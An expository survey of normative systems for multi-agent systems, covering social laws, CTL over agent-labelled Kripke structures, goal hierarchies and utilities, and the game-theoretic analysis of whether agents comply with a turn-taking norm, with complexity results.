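# Norms as games in multi-agent systems: agents with ranked goals and the computational complexity of compliance

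## Background: systems, rules, games and measures of difficulty

A normative system is a set of rules that forbid agents in a shared system from making certain moves. The agents may be robots in a warehouse, programs on a network or people. Each chooses its own actions, and those actions help or hinder the others. Computer scientists also call a normative system a norm or a social law. They use logic to state exactly what a rule changes about a system, game theory to work out whether the agents have reason to follow it, and complexity theory to measure how much computation it takes to answer these questions.

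### Rules for agents that different people build

The formal study of such rules took shape in the early 1990s. *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1992) addresses a problem that arises when several people build agents for one environment. Each agent works well alone, but together they block passages, take objects that others need and collide. A longer treatment that followed, *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995), gives the example of a Stanford project to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, with members of the department each programming their own.

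They reject two extreme answers. The first is to have one programmer write the code for every robot, but no single person is likely to control them all, and each new robot would force a rewrite. The second is to let programmers do as they please and have the robots settle conflicts as they arise, through a central controller or by negotiation. The controller may then be overwhelmed by requests, or the robots may have to negotiate at every step. A social law falls between these extremes. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two meet head-on, and none has to consult a controller or negotiate. Each programmer gives up plans that use the left side but is guaranteed that the other robots will keep right too.

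How much the law forbids can greatly affect how long trips take, as Shoham and Tennenholtz show for robots on a grid of n × n squares. Their simplest law sends every robot along one fixed route that snakes through the whole grid. This prevents collisions, but a trip to a nearby square can take on the order of n² steps. A more elaborate law lays a coarse grid of one-way streets over the fine one, adds priority rules at junctions, and relies on each robot to sense others one square away. If the robots are few relative to the grid, a trip that would take a lone robot t steps now takes roughly t + 2n, so a trip of length n takes about three times as long. The second law also prevents every collision, while leaving more of the planning to the programmers.

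All these guarantees assume, as Shoham and Tennenholtz state openly, that every programmer obeys the laws and can count on the others to do the same. Much recent work still sets motive aside. In *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, Shi and Naumov (2025) look for the least restrictive law in cases such as three factories that will kill the fish in a river if they all dump waste on the same day. They call a law "useful" if the bad outcome never occurs when everyone obeys it, and their model leaves out what the factories want.

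The assumption that every agent complies is hard to defend for any large system. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, sort failures to comply by cause. Some agents never learn of the rule because a message gets lost. Others know the rule and break it because they benefit from doing so. Others, such as computer viruses, break it without serving any sensible interest. A designer would welcome some breaches. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a robot guide dog that should disobey when its owner orders it forward on a green light while a car is running the red. They argue that designers can write constraints for every situation in advance only in small, controlled environments, so agents elsewhere will sometimes need to disobey.

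A designer who knows what the agents want can predict self-interested breaches better than the other kinds. Tennenholtz (1998) took an early step in this direction with "stable" social laws, which make it irrational for an agent to deviate. *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) went further and gave each agent a ranked list of goals, written as logical formulas, which the agent uses to decide whether to comply.

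### The system as a graph

That picture is a Kripke structure: a directed graph whose points are the possible states of the system and whose arrows are the possible transitions from one state to the next. Ågotnes and colleagues add a label to each arrow that names the agent who causes it. In full, an agent-labelled Kripke structure is a tuple K = ⟨S, S₀, R, A, α, V⟩, where

- S is a finite, non-empty set of states, and S₀ is the non-empty set of states in which the system may start;
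- R is the set of transitions, each a pair (x, y) that leads from state x to state y, with at least one transition out of every state;
- A = {1, …, n} is the set of agents, and α assigns to each transition the agent who causes it;
- V assigns to each state the basic facts that are true there.

Only one agent acts at a time. Ågotnes and colleagues chose this for simplicity and remark that their analysis does not depend on it.

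The running example has two agents and one resource that they cannot share, say a printer. Agent 1 holds the resource in state s, and agent 2 holds it in state t. The symbol p₁ stands for "agent 1 has the resource", which is true only in s, and p₂ stands for "agent 2 has the resource", which is true only in t. Whoever holds the resource can keep it or hand it over, which gives four transitions. Agent 1 causes (s, s) by keeping it and (s, t) by handing it over; agent 2 causes (t, t) and (t, s) in the same way. The system may start in either state.

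A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each step follows a transition, and it represents one complete history of the system. In the path s, s, s, …, agent 1 never releases the resource, while in s, t, s, t, …, the resource changes hands at every step. Even this small graph has infinitely many paths, so a designer needs a compact way to make claims about all of them.

### Stating what the system guarantees

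Computation Tree Logic, or CTL, is a language for describing how a system can behave over time. Every temporal claim in CTL pairs two symbols. The first is A ("on every path from here") or E ("on at least one path from here"). The second, which gives the time, is ○ ("in the next state"), ◇ ("at some point, now or later"), □ ("always, from now on") or U ("until"). The ordinary connectives "not", "and" and "or" combine such claims into longer ones.

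The table gives eight formulas in words, with their values in state s. The third column is for the original system, and the fourth is for the same system without the transition (s, s), which means agent 1 may no longer keep the resource.

| Formula | Read aloud | At s, all transitions | At s, without (s, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E○p₂ | Agent 2 may have the resource in the next state | true | true |
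| A○p₂ | Agent 2 is certain to have it in the next state | false | true |
| E◇p₂ | Agent 2 may get it at some point | true | true |
| A◇p₂ | Agent 2 is certain to get it at some point | false | true |
| E□p₁ | Agent 1 may keep it for ever | true | false |
| A□p₁ | Agent 1 is certain to keep it for ever | false | false |
| E(p₁ U p₂) | Agent 1 may have it until agent 2 gets it | true | true |
| A(p₁ U p₂) | Agent 1 is certain to have it until agent 2 gets it, and agent 2 is certain to get it | false | true |

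"Until" requires the second condition to eventually come true, so the last formula fails in the original system, where agent 1 may hold on forever.

Formulas also nest. A□E◇p₂ means that, whatever has happened so far, a future in which agent 2 gets the resource remains possible. This holds in the original system, but agent 2 may still never get the resource, because agent 1 may never choose that future. The much stronger formula A□A◇p₂ means that, at every point of every history, agent 2 has the resource or will get it later, so it never waits forever. A structure K satisfies a formula φ, written K ⊨ φ, when φ is true in every starting state of K.

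In CTL, each temporal symbol must be paired with its own A or E. A richer logic, CTL\*, drops this requirement and lets people write some claims more naturally, but checking them takes more computation. Ågotnes and colleagues give this as their reason for accepting CTL's clumsier notation.

### What a norm is

A normative system η over a structure K is a set of forbidden transitions, η ⊆ R, that leaves at least one permitted transition (one in R \ η) out of every state. Without this requirement, a set of bans could bring the whole system to a halt. An individual agent may still have no permitted move in some state, as long as another agent has one. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026), which presents a logic for granting and revoking agents' actions, uses the stronger condition that every agent keeps at least one action in every state. A ban that would remove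 an agent's last action in a state has no effect on that agent there.

Implementing a norm means deleting the transitions it forbids. The result, written K † η, has the same states, agents and facts as K but fewer transitions. The last column of the table above therefore describes K † η for η = {(s, s)}. K † η represents the system as it runs *if every agent complies*, and some may not. Deleting a transition need not mean that agents are physically prevented from making it.

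In the resource example, a norm has three options at each state: forbid nothing, forbid keeping, or forbid handing over. It cannot forbid both, because the state would then have no exit. With three options at s and three at t, there are nine norms. The four transitions have sixteen subsets, but the other seven leave s, t or both without an exit. The numbering below follows Ågotnes and colleagues.

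| | Agent 2 is free | Agent 2 must hand over | Agent 2 must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is free** | η₀ = ∅ | η₂ = {(t, t)} | η₅ = {(t, s)} |
| **Agent 1 must hand over** | η₁ = {(s, s)} | η₃ = {(s, s), (t, t)} | η₆ = {(s, s), (t, s)} |
| **Agent 1 must keep** | η₄ = {(s, t)} | η₇ = {(t, t), (s, t)} | η₈ = {(s, t), (t, s)} |

The empty norm, η₀, changes nothing. Under η₃, the agents strictly alternate. η₆ gives the resource permanently to agent 2, η₇ gives it permanently to agent 1, and η₈ keeps it where it starts. Ågotnes and colleagues call a norm that contains (s, t) unfair, because on every path one agent ends up with the resource permanently.

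Some later models let agents act simultaneously. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman defined one such model, the concurrent game structure, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*. Every agent picks a move at each step, and the combination of moves determines the next state. A norm on such a structure forbids certain actions, and therefore every transition in which an agent takes one of them.

The matching logic is Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL). Its formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩◇φ means that the group C has a strategy that brings about φ at some point, whatever the other agents do. Alur and colleagues illustrate what ATL adds to CTL with an example of processors that share a memory. CTL can express that processor a can read a memory cell if all the processors cooperate, while ATL can express that a can read it even if the others try to prevent it.

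### Games and equilibrium

An agent deciding whether to follow a rule has to consider what the other agents will do, and game theory describes such decisions. A game in strategic form consists of a set of players 1, …, n and, for each player i, a set of strategies and a utility function Uᵢ that assigns a number to every combination of one strategy per player. Each player chooses once, without first seeing the others' choices.

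A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. For example, two robots approaching each other in a corridor can each keep to its right or its left, and both value a clear passage at 1 and a collision at 0. In each cell, the first number is robot 1's payoff.

| | Robot 2 keeps right | Robot 2 keeps left |
|---|---|---|
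| **Robot 1 keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot 1 keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both "right, right" and "left, left" are equilibria. A "keep right" law settles which one the robots play, and then no robot has a reason to break it. Tennenholtz calls such a rule a convention because it fixes one joint action, whereas a social law in general only rules out some actions and leaves several open.

Agents may have no reason to follow a rule even when they would all be better off if everyone followed it. Suppose that the two robots share a charging station and the rule is to keep visits short. If both comply, each gets 2. If only one overstays, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both overstay, each gets 1. Each robot does better by overstaying whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to overstay, although both would get more if they both complied.

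Nash equilibrium is also a limited test of stability. It rules out only gains from one player deviating alone, so two players may still gain by deviating together. Some games have several equilibria, and some have none unless the players may randomise. Randomising means little for agents whose goals are only ranked, because a ranking gives no quantities to average. In the game that Ågotnes and colleagues define, each agent either complies or does not.

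### Measuring how hard a question is

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Researchers treat a problem as tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time. They classify problems by the worst case, so a problem in a hard class may still have many easy instances.

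The classes NP and coNP depend on the difference between finding an answer and checking one. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow asks the reader to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than going through all the candidates. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a group like this exists, for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof, usually a single counterexample.

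| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Questions that an algorithm can settle in polynomial time | Does this structure satisfy this CTL formula? |
| NP | Questions in which every "yes" has a short, quickly checked proof | Can some choice of true and false for the variables make this formula true? |
| coNP | Questions in which every "no" has such a proof | Is this formula true under every choice? |
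| Σ2p | Questions of the form "is there an x such that for every y …?", with a quick check once x and y are given | Can some choice for the first group of variables make this formula true whatever the choice for the second? |
| #P | Counting problems: how many short proofs are there? | How many choices make this formula true? |
| PSPACE | Questions that an algorithm can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Does this structure satisfy this CTL\* formula? |
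| EXPTIME | Questions that an algorithm can settle in time 2 to the power of some polynomial | Does any structure at all satisfy this CTL formula? |

Σ2p, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, arises naturally in problems about norms. One example is deciding whether there is a norm that secures the objective as long as at least half of the agents comply, whichever half that is. This is a Σ2p problem because a single norm must work against every possible group of rule-breakers. Even checking a given norm against all those groups may be slow.

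P is contained in both NP and coNP, which are contained in Σ2p. Σ2p is contained in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. #P differs from these classes because its answers are numbers. As Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Toda proved that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to #P, so a fast method of counting would also let us solve every problem in Σ2p quickly.

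A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it, meaning that any of them can be quickly translated into it. A problem that meets the second condition, whether or not it belongs to the class, is called hard for the class, as in "NP-hard". To prove a new problem NP-hard, a researcher shows how to rewrite every instance of a known NP-hard problem, usually the formula question in the NP row, as an instance of the new one. Since NP-complete problems translate into one another, a polynomial-time method for one would yield a polynomial-time method for all of them. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that designing a useful social law is NP-complete in general.

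As of early December 2026, nobody had proved that no such method exists, so the question of whether P equals NP was still open. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) was 96 per cent confident that the two classes differ. He also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implied that NP-complete problems such as the formula question need fully exponential time. "NP-complete" therefore means that no polynomial-time method is known and that most experts expect none, but it no longer supports the claim that the running time must be exponential. Theorists have proved, however, that EXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time method.

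Checking a norm can take far less computation than finding one. To check whether a given norm makes a CTL formula true, a computer deletes the forbidden transitions and evaluates the formula in what remains, and both steps take polynomial time. To find a suitable norm, it may have to search a very large set. A structure with two ways out of each of its n states has 3ⁿ norms, which is nine for the two states of the resource example and more than 10¹⁹ for forty states. A faster method than trying them all may exist in a particular case, but often none is known. Galimullin and colleagues found the same difference in their logic of granted and revoked actions, where checking what a given change achieves takes polynomial time but deciding whether any change of limited size achieves a stated result is NP-complete.

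"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the whole graph. Engineers seldom write out a graph state by state. They describe a system through its variables, and thirty yes-or-no variables already produce about a billion states. Alur and colleagues note that the number of states is typically exponential in the length of such a description. In *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues show that the complexity of checking a formula in a version of CTL for reasoning about norms ranges from P-complete to EXPTIME-hard. It depends on whether the input lists the states or describes them symbolically, and on whether it specifies the norms that the formulas mention.

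## Ranking an agent's goals and measuring what a norm is worth to it

Implementing a norm changes what a system guarantees, and an agent's ranked list of goals determines whether the agent welcomes the change. Ågotnes and colleagues use this list to compute a number for any system. Comparing the numbers with and without a norm shows whether the norm helps or harms the agent.

### Goal hierarchies, utility and benefit

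A goal hierarchy for agent i is a finite sequence of CTL formulas γᵢ = (φ₀, φ₁, …, φₖ), ordered from least to most desired. The bottom goal φ₀ is always ⊤, which is true everywhere, so every system satisfies at least one goal. An agent that has secured one goal is assumed not to care about those below it.

The utility of a structure K for agent i is the index of the highest goal that K guarantees:

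uᵢ(K) = max { j : 0 ≤ j ≤ k and K ⊨ φⱼ }

A goal counts only if the system guarantees it from every starting state. Computing the utility takes at most k + 1 checks of a CTL formula, so it can be done in polynomial time.

The benefit of a norm η to agent i is the change in utility that the norm brings about if everyone complies:

δᵢ(K, η) = uᵢ(K † η) − uᵢ(K)

A poorly ordered list can make some utilities impossible. If φ₂ logically implies φ₅, any system that satisfies φ₂ also satisfies φ₅, so its utility is at least 5 and no system can have utility 2. Ågotnes and colleagues call a hierarchy monotonic if each goal implies the one below it, which avoids this problem unless two goals are equivalent. A monotonic hierarchy can be built by adding a condition at each level: the robot may reach its destination, the robot is certain to reach it, and the robot is certain to reach it and never has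 to cross the loading bay. Ågotnes and colleagues do not require hierarchies to be monotonic, and the one in their own example is not.

### Nine goals and nine norms

In the resource example, each agent wants the resource as often and for as long as possible. The table gives the hierarchy from Ågotnes's lecture *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* (2012).

| Level | Formula | What agent i wants |
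|---|---|---|
| 8 | A□pᵢ | It is certain to have the resource always |
| 7 | A◇E□pᵢ | It is certain to reach a point from which it may keep the resource forever |
| 6 | A□A◇pᵢ | At every point, it is certain to have the resource then or later |
| 5 | E◇A□pᵢ | It may reach a point from which it is certain to keep the resource forever |
| 4 | A□E◇pᵢ | At every point, it still has a chance of the resource |
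| 3 | E◇E□pᵢ | It may reach a point from which it may keep the resource forever |
| 2 | E□E◇pᵢ | On at least one path, it always has a chance of the resource |
| 1 | E◇pᵢ | It may have the resource at some point |
| 0 | ⊤ | Nothing |

Without a norm, both agents have utility 4. Goal 4 holds because whoever has the resource may always hand it over. Goal 5 fails for the same reason, since no agent is ever certain to keep the resource. If the system starts with the other agent in possession, goal 8 fails immediately, and goals 6 and 7 fail because that agent may never give the resource up.

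The next table shows the same calculation for all nine norms. Its third column lists the goals above level 0 that agent 1 secures. By symmetry, the list for agent 2 is the same except that η₁ swaps with η₂, η₄ with η₅, and η₆ with η₇.

| Norm | Rule | Goals agent 1 secures | u₁ | u₂ | δ₁ | δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η₀ | No prohibition | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| η₁ | Agent 1 must hand over | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
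| η₂ | Agent 2 must hand over | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| η₃ | Both must hand over | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| η₄ | Agent 1 must keep | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| η₅ | Agent 2 must keep | none | 0 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| η₆ | Agent 1 must hand over, agent 2 must keep | none | 0 | 7 | −4 | 3 |
| η₇ | Agent 2 must hand over, agent 1 must keep | 1 to 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| η₈ | Both must keep | none | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

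Only η₃, under which the agents take turns, benefits both. Under η₈ one agent will have the resource forever, but both have utility 0 because the system may start in either state, so neither can be sure of getting the resource.

These values depend heavily on the uncertainty about which state the system starts in. If it always started in s, with agent 1 in possession, agent 1 would have utility 7 without any norm, since it could keep the resource. Turn-taking would reduce that to 6. The fair norm benefits both agents only because neither knows who will start with the resource.

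Because goals are CTL formulas, the measure also does not distinguish between what other agents could do to an agent and what it could do to itself. With all transitions allowed, A□p₁ is false even in s, where agent 1 alone decides whether to give up the resource. The ATL formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩□p₁, "agent 1 can make sure that it always has the resource", is true there. Ågotnes and colleagues mention that goals could be ATL formulas instead. These would better suit an agent that trusts its own future choices.

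*Normative System Games* gives a different goal 7, A□(A◇pᵢ ∧ E□pᵢ). This formula requires that agent i can, at every point, keep the resource from then on, so it must have the resource at every point. That makes the formula equivalent to goal 8, and both fail if the other agent has the resource at the start. With this goal 7, every utility of 7 in the table would drop to 6. The 2007 table also gives 8 as the higher utility under η₆ and η₇, which neither version of the hierarchy supports.

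The difference affects the verdict on the fair norm. With the lecture's goal 7, an agent that breaks η₃ while the other complies moves from 6 to 7, so it has a reason to break it. With the goal printed in 2007, it would stay at 6 and gain nothing. The payoffs in the 2007 paper include this gain, so the lecture's formula is very probably what the authors meant. (One of the lecture's slides gives η₃ as {(s, s), (s, t)}, which would leave s without an exit. Later slides have the correct {(s, s), (t, t)}.)

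### Why the numbers only rank

The utilities from 0 to 8 are positions in a list, not quantities. Suppose agent 2 inserts ten more goals between levels 6 and 7, none of which any of the nine norms achieves. Its utility under η₁ rises from 7 to 17, and the sum of both agents' utilities under η₁ rises from 11 to 21, which exceeds the total of 12 under the fair norm, η₃. A designer who picked the norm with the highest total would now switch from η₃ to η₁, although both agents rank the nine norms exactly as before.

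Economists call such a measure ordinal. It shows which of two systems a single agent prefers, but not by how much. Agent 2 gets a benefit of 3 from η₁ and 2 from η₃, so it prefers η₁, but we can't infer that it values η₁ one and a half times as much. Nor can we compare utilities between agents. If agent 1 has utility 7 and agent 2 has 6, agent 1 need not be more satisfied. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore rule out total welfare as a standard for judging norms. They keep standards that compare each agent only with itself, such as whether another norm would make every agent better off.

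They also describe a version in which each agent assigns a number to each of its goals, on a scale that means the same for all agents. The utility of a system to an agent is the largest number assigned to any of that agent's goals that the system satisfies. Their complexity results hold for this version too. The hard part is justifying the common scale, which the mathematics does not do. There may be no basis for such a scale when different people build the agents.

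### Goals that survive new prohibitions

An agent can sometimes tell that a norm will not hurt it without knowing what the norm forbids, because a prohibition only removes paths. A claim that is true of all paths stays true when some are removed, and a claim that a certain path exists stays true when more are added. Ågotnes and colleagues take this observation from *Social laws in alternating time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2007).

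To make it exact, they single out two parts of CTL. *Universal* formulas, written μ, quantify only over all paths, and *existential* formulas, written ε, only over some path:

μ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬p | μ ∨ μ | A○μ | A□μ | A(μ U μ)

ε ::= ⊤ | p | ¬p | ε ∨ ε | E○ε | E□ε | E(ε U ε)

Here p is any basic fact. A◇μ abbreviates A(⊤ U μ), and E◇ε abbreviates E(⊤ U ε). Only basic facts may be negated, because negating a claim about all paths produces a claim about some path.

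**Theorem.** Let K₁ and K₂ have the same states, agents and facts, and let every transition of K₁ also be a transition of K₂. Then, in every state s:

- a universal formula that is true at s in K₂ is true at s in K₁;
- an existential formula that is true at s in K₁ is true at s in K₂.

**Proof.** Every path of K₁ is also a path of K₂. We use induction on the length of the formula. Basic facts and their negations have the same value in both structures, and "or" preserves the claim if it holds for both parts.

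For the universal case, suppose that A□μ is true at s in K₂. Any path from s in K₁ is also a path in K₂, so μ is true in K₂ at every state on it. By the induction hypothesis, μ is also true at these states in K₁, so A□μ is true at s in K₁. For A○μ, the same argument applies to only the next state on each path. For A(μ₁ U μ₂), it applies to μ₂ at the position where μ₂ becomes true in K₂, and to μ₁ at the positions before it.

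For the existential case, suppose that E□ε is true at s in K₁. Then K₁ has a path from s on which ε is always true. K₂ has the same path, and by the induction hypothesis ε is true along it in K₂ too. The cases of E○ε and E(ε₁ U ε₂) are similar. ∎

K † η is always related to K in this way, with K † η as the smaller structure. So if the highest goal an agent now achieves is universal, no new norm can lower its utility, because that goal will remain true and a higher one may become true. If the highest goal it achieves under a norm is existential, repealing the norm cannot lower its utility.

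An agent that took the place of agent 1 might want only assurances, with the hierarchy (⊤, A□A◇p₁, A□p₁). Its utility would be 0 without a norm and 1 under turn-taking, and no norm could make it worse off. Another agent might want only opportunities, with the hierarchy (⊤, E◇p₁, E□E◇p₁, E◇E□p₁). It would start at its maximum utility of 3, and turn-taking would reduce this to 2 because keeping the resource forever would no longer be possible. A norm can lower the utility of an agent that wants only opportunities but can never raise it.

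The theorem also applies if only some agents comply, because a system that loses only some of the forbidden transitions is still a smaller version of K. An agent whose goals are all universal is therefore never worse off with a norm than without one, no matter who breaks it. Breaking the norm only adds transitions, so this agent can't gain by breaking it, and an agent whose goals are all existential can't lose by doing so.

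The theorem does not cover the many goals that mix the two quantifiers. In the resource example, goals 1, 2 and 3 are existential, goals 6 and 8 are universal, and goals 4, 5 and 7 are mixed. Goal 7 for agent 1 is false without a norm, becomes true if agent 2 must hand over the resource, and becomes false again if agent 1 must hand it over as well. Both agents start with goal 4, a mixed goal, as their highest, so neither can tell in advance whether a new norm will help or harm it.

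### Other ways to model priority

The ranked list developed from simpler models. In work presented in 2004, van der Hoek and colleagues judged a social law by whether it secures one objective for the whole system, and left out what individual agents want. Wooldridge and van der Hoek (2005), in *On obligations and normative ability*, then gave each agent a single goal. Knobbout and Dastani (2012), in *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, describe this model and the ranked lists of 2007 as two approaches to the question of whether a set of norms is stable given the agents' preferences.

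That question is too easy when each agent has a single goal, because the agent then has only two levels of utility, 0 and 1. If a norm makes every agent strictly better off, it must move them all from 0 to 1, which is their maximum, so none can gain by breaking it. An agent can be tempted to break a norm that benefits everyone only if it has at least three levels of utility: what it gets without the norm, what it gets if all comply, and something better that it gets by breaking the norm while the others comply. In the resource example these are levels 4, 6 and 7.

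When an agent has several goals, the modeller must also decide how to compare two outcomes that each satisfy some of them. Ågotnes and colleagues compare outcomes only by the highest-ranked goal each one satisfies. A lexicographic ranking compares them goal by goal, starting with the most important, until it reaches a goal that only one outcome satisfies, and ranks that outcome higher.

The two rules give different results for the norm η₁, which obliges agent 1 to hand over the resource and leaves agent 2 free. Agent 1 secures goals 1, 2, 3 and 4 without the norm, but only goals 1, 2 and 4 with it. Its best goal is goal 4 in both cases, so under the best-goal rule agent 1 is indifferent and has no reason to break the norm. Under the lexicographic ranking, losing goal 3, the chance to keep the resource forever, makes the norm worse than no norm, so agent 1 would break it. The lexicographic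 ranking never reverses a strict preference under the best-goal rule, but it breaks ties, and this may change whether an agent complies.

Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and Lang, in *Compact preference representation for Boolean games*, study this choice in a simpler kind of game. In a Boolean game, each player controls some true-or-false variables and sets them once, and its goals are formulas about the variables of all players. Bonzon and colleagues sort each player's goals into levels of priority, possibly with several goals on a level, and compare three rules:

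- *Leximin* counts the satisfied goals on the most important level, and moves down a level only if the counts are equal.
- *Discrimin* also moves down level by level but compares sets of goals. One outcome beats another if, on the first level where they differ, it satisfies all the goals that the other does and at least one more.
- *Best-out* finds the most important level on which some goal fails, and prefers the outcome whose first failure is on a less important level.

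When each level has one goal, leximin and discrimin both reduce to the lexicographic ranking. Best-out stops at the first goal that fails, while the rule of Ågotnes and colleagues stops at the first that succeeds. In the resource example, best-out would make both agents indifferent between all nine norms, because goal 8 fails under each of them.

One of their examples shows that the equilibria can depend on the rule. Player 1 controls a and c, and player 2 controls b. Player 1's most important goal is that a is true, and its next goals are that b is false and that c is true. Player 2's most important goals are that b is false and that c is false, and its next goal is that a is false. Under leximin and discrimin, the only equilibrium has a and c true and b false. Under best-out, making all three true is also an equilibrium. Since player 1 has made c true, player 2 can't meet all of its most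 important goals, and under best-out it then does no better by making b false.

Lower-priority goals can also destabilize an outcome that is stable for the higher ones. Bonzon and colleagues prove that, under each of the three rules, an equilibrium of the full game remains one if the players ignore their least important level. The converse does not hold, since one of their games has an equilibrium when each player considers only its top goal but none under best-out when each also considers a second goal.

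They add that people may find it hard to express what they want as prioritised goals. As an alternative, they use CP-nets, in which a player states which value it prefers for each variable, given the values of certain other variables. If the combined dependencies of all the players contain no cycle, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

*Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, 2015) studies systems that, like those with norms, run indefinitely. The players all move at once and can base each move on the states visited so far, while an agent in the model of Ågotnes and colleagues decides only once whether to comply. An *ordered objective* consists of n goals and a rule for ranking the 2ⁿ combinations of goals met and missed. One such rule, "maximise", compares combinations by the highest goal met. It is the same as best goal reached, except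 that it applies to a single history of the system and not to everything the system guarantees.

Bouyer and colleagues also measure how the rule affects the difficulty of deciding whether a game has an equilibrium in which each player's result lies between two given bounds. The last two columns of the table give their findings for two kinds of goal: visiting certain states infinitely often, and visiting them at least once. The two columns before these apply each rule to agent 1 in the resource example.

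| Rule | What counts | Turn-taking (η₃) compared with no norm | η₁ compared with no norm | Goals to visit infinitely often | Goals to visit once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | The best goal met | better | equal | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Lexicographic | The most important goal on which two outcomes differ | better | worse | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Counting | The number of goals met | equal | worse | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
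| Subset | Whether one outcome meets all the goals of the other and more | not comparable | worse | P-complete | NP-complete |

The best-goal rule is among the easiest to compute with, but it is the only one of the four under which η₁ does not leave agent 1 worse off. Counting can also rank norms in the opposite order from the best-goal rule. Agent 1 secures five goals if it must keep the resource (η₄) and four under turn-taking, so η₄ ranks higher by counting, while turn-taking ranks higher under the best-goal rule, by 6 to 5. The modeller can also add up the weights of all satisfied goals. Equal weights reproduce counting, and weights that double from each level to the next reproduce the lexicographic ranking.

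All four rules agree if the hierarchy is monotonic. An agent then secures every goal from level 0 up to its utility, so the best goal it secures determines the rest. A designer who can write the agents' goals in this form does not have to choose a rule.

A designer who does not know how the agents rank their outcomes can look for stability under the subset rule. As Bouyer and colleagues point out, an equilibrium under that rule is an equilibrium under every rule by which meeting more goals never makes a player worse off. The fair norm, η₃, is not stable under the subset rule. If agent 1 breaks it while agent 2 complies, agent 1 meets goals 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, which are all the goals it met under turn-taking plus two more. Whether turn-taking is better than no norm depends on the rule, but under all four rules in the table, each agent has a reason to break it as long as the other complies.

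## The choice to comply as a game

Whether an agent gains by breaking a rule often depends on whether the others follow it. Under turn-taking, each agent prefers to break the rule if the other complies, but this preference alone doesn't determine what two agents who both know about it will do. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore turn every norm into a game in strategic form.

### From a norm to a payoff table

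The players are the agents of the system. Each has two strategies, C (comply with the norm) and D (defect from it). Each agent chooses once, before the system starts, and its choice covers everything the norm forbids it to do.

Only the prohibitions of the agents who comply take effect. For a group of agents G, the part of the norm η that binds G is

η ↾ G = {(x, y) ∈ η : α(x, y) ∈ G}

where α(x, y) is the agent who causes the transition from x to y. If S is a combination of choices and G is the set of agents who play C in it, the payoff of agent i is the benefit it gets from this reduced norm:

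Uᵢ(S) = δᵢ(K, η ↾ G) = uᵢ(K † (η ↾ G)) − uᵢ(K)

If everyone complies, the reduced norm is η itself. If nobody complies, it is empty, and every agent gets 0.

An agent that plays D keeps its forbidden transitions in the graph, so it may break the rule but need not do so at every opportunity. The possibility alone can lower the other agents' utility, because a goal counts only if the system guarantees it.

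### The game for turn-taking

For the fair norm, η₃ = {(s, s), (t, t)}, there are four cases:

- If both comply, η₃ takes full effect. Both utilities rise from 4 to 6, so the payoffs are (2, 2).
- If only agent 1 complies, the ban on (s, s) remains, which is the norm η₁. Agent 1 stays at 4 and agent 2 rises to 7, so the payoffs are (0, 3).
- If only agent 2 complies, the ban on (t, t) remains, which is η₂, and the payoffs are (3, 0).
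- If neither complies, nothing changes, and the payoffs are (0, 0).

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Full compliance is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. The other three cells are equilibria. If only agent 1 complies, agent 2 already has its highest payoff, and agent 1 gets 0 whether it complies or defects. The same holds with the roles reversed. If both defect, an agent that switched to complying would still get 0.

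In this game, as in the charging-station game, each agent is tempted to break a rule that benefits both. The charging-station game is a strict prisoner's dilemma: an agent that complies alone does worse than if both defect, so each agent always does better by defecting. In this game, an agent does better by defecting only if the other complies. If the other defects, its own choice makes no difference to it. The model therefore does not rule out an outcome in which one agent hands over the resource every time and the other keeps it as long as it likes.

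This depends on the best-goal rule, which ignores that an agent complying alone loses goal 3. Under a lexicographic ranking, agent 1 strictly ranks the four outcomes, from best to worst, as defecting while agent 2 complies, mutual compliance, mutual defection and complying alone. This is a strict prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is mutual defection.

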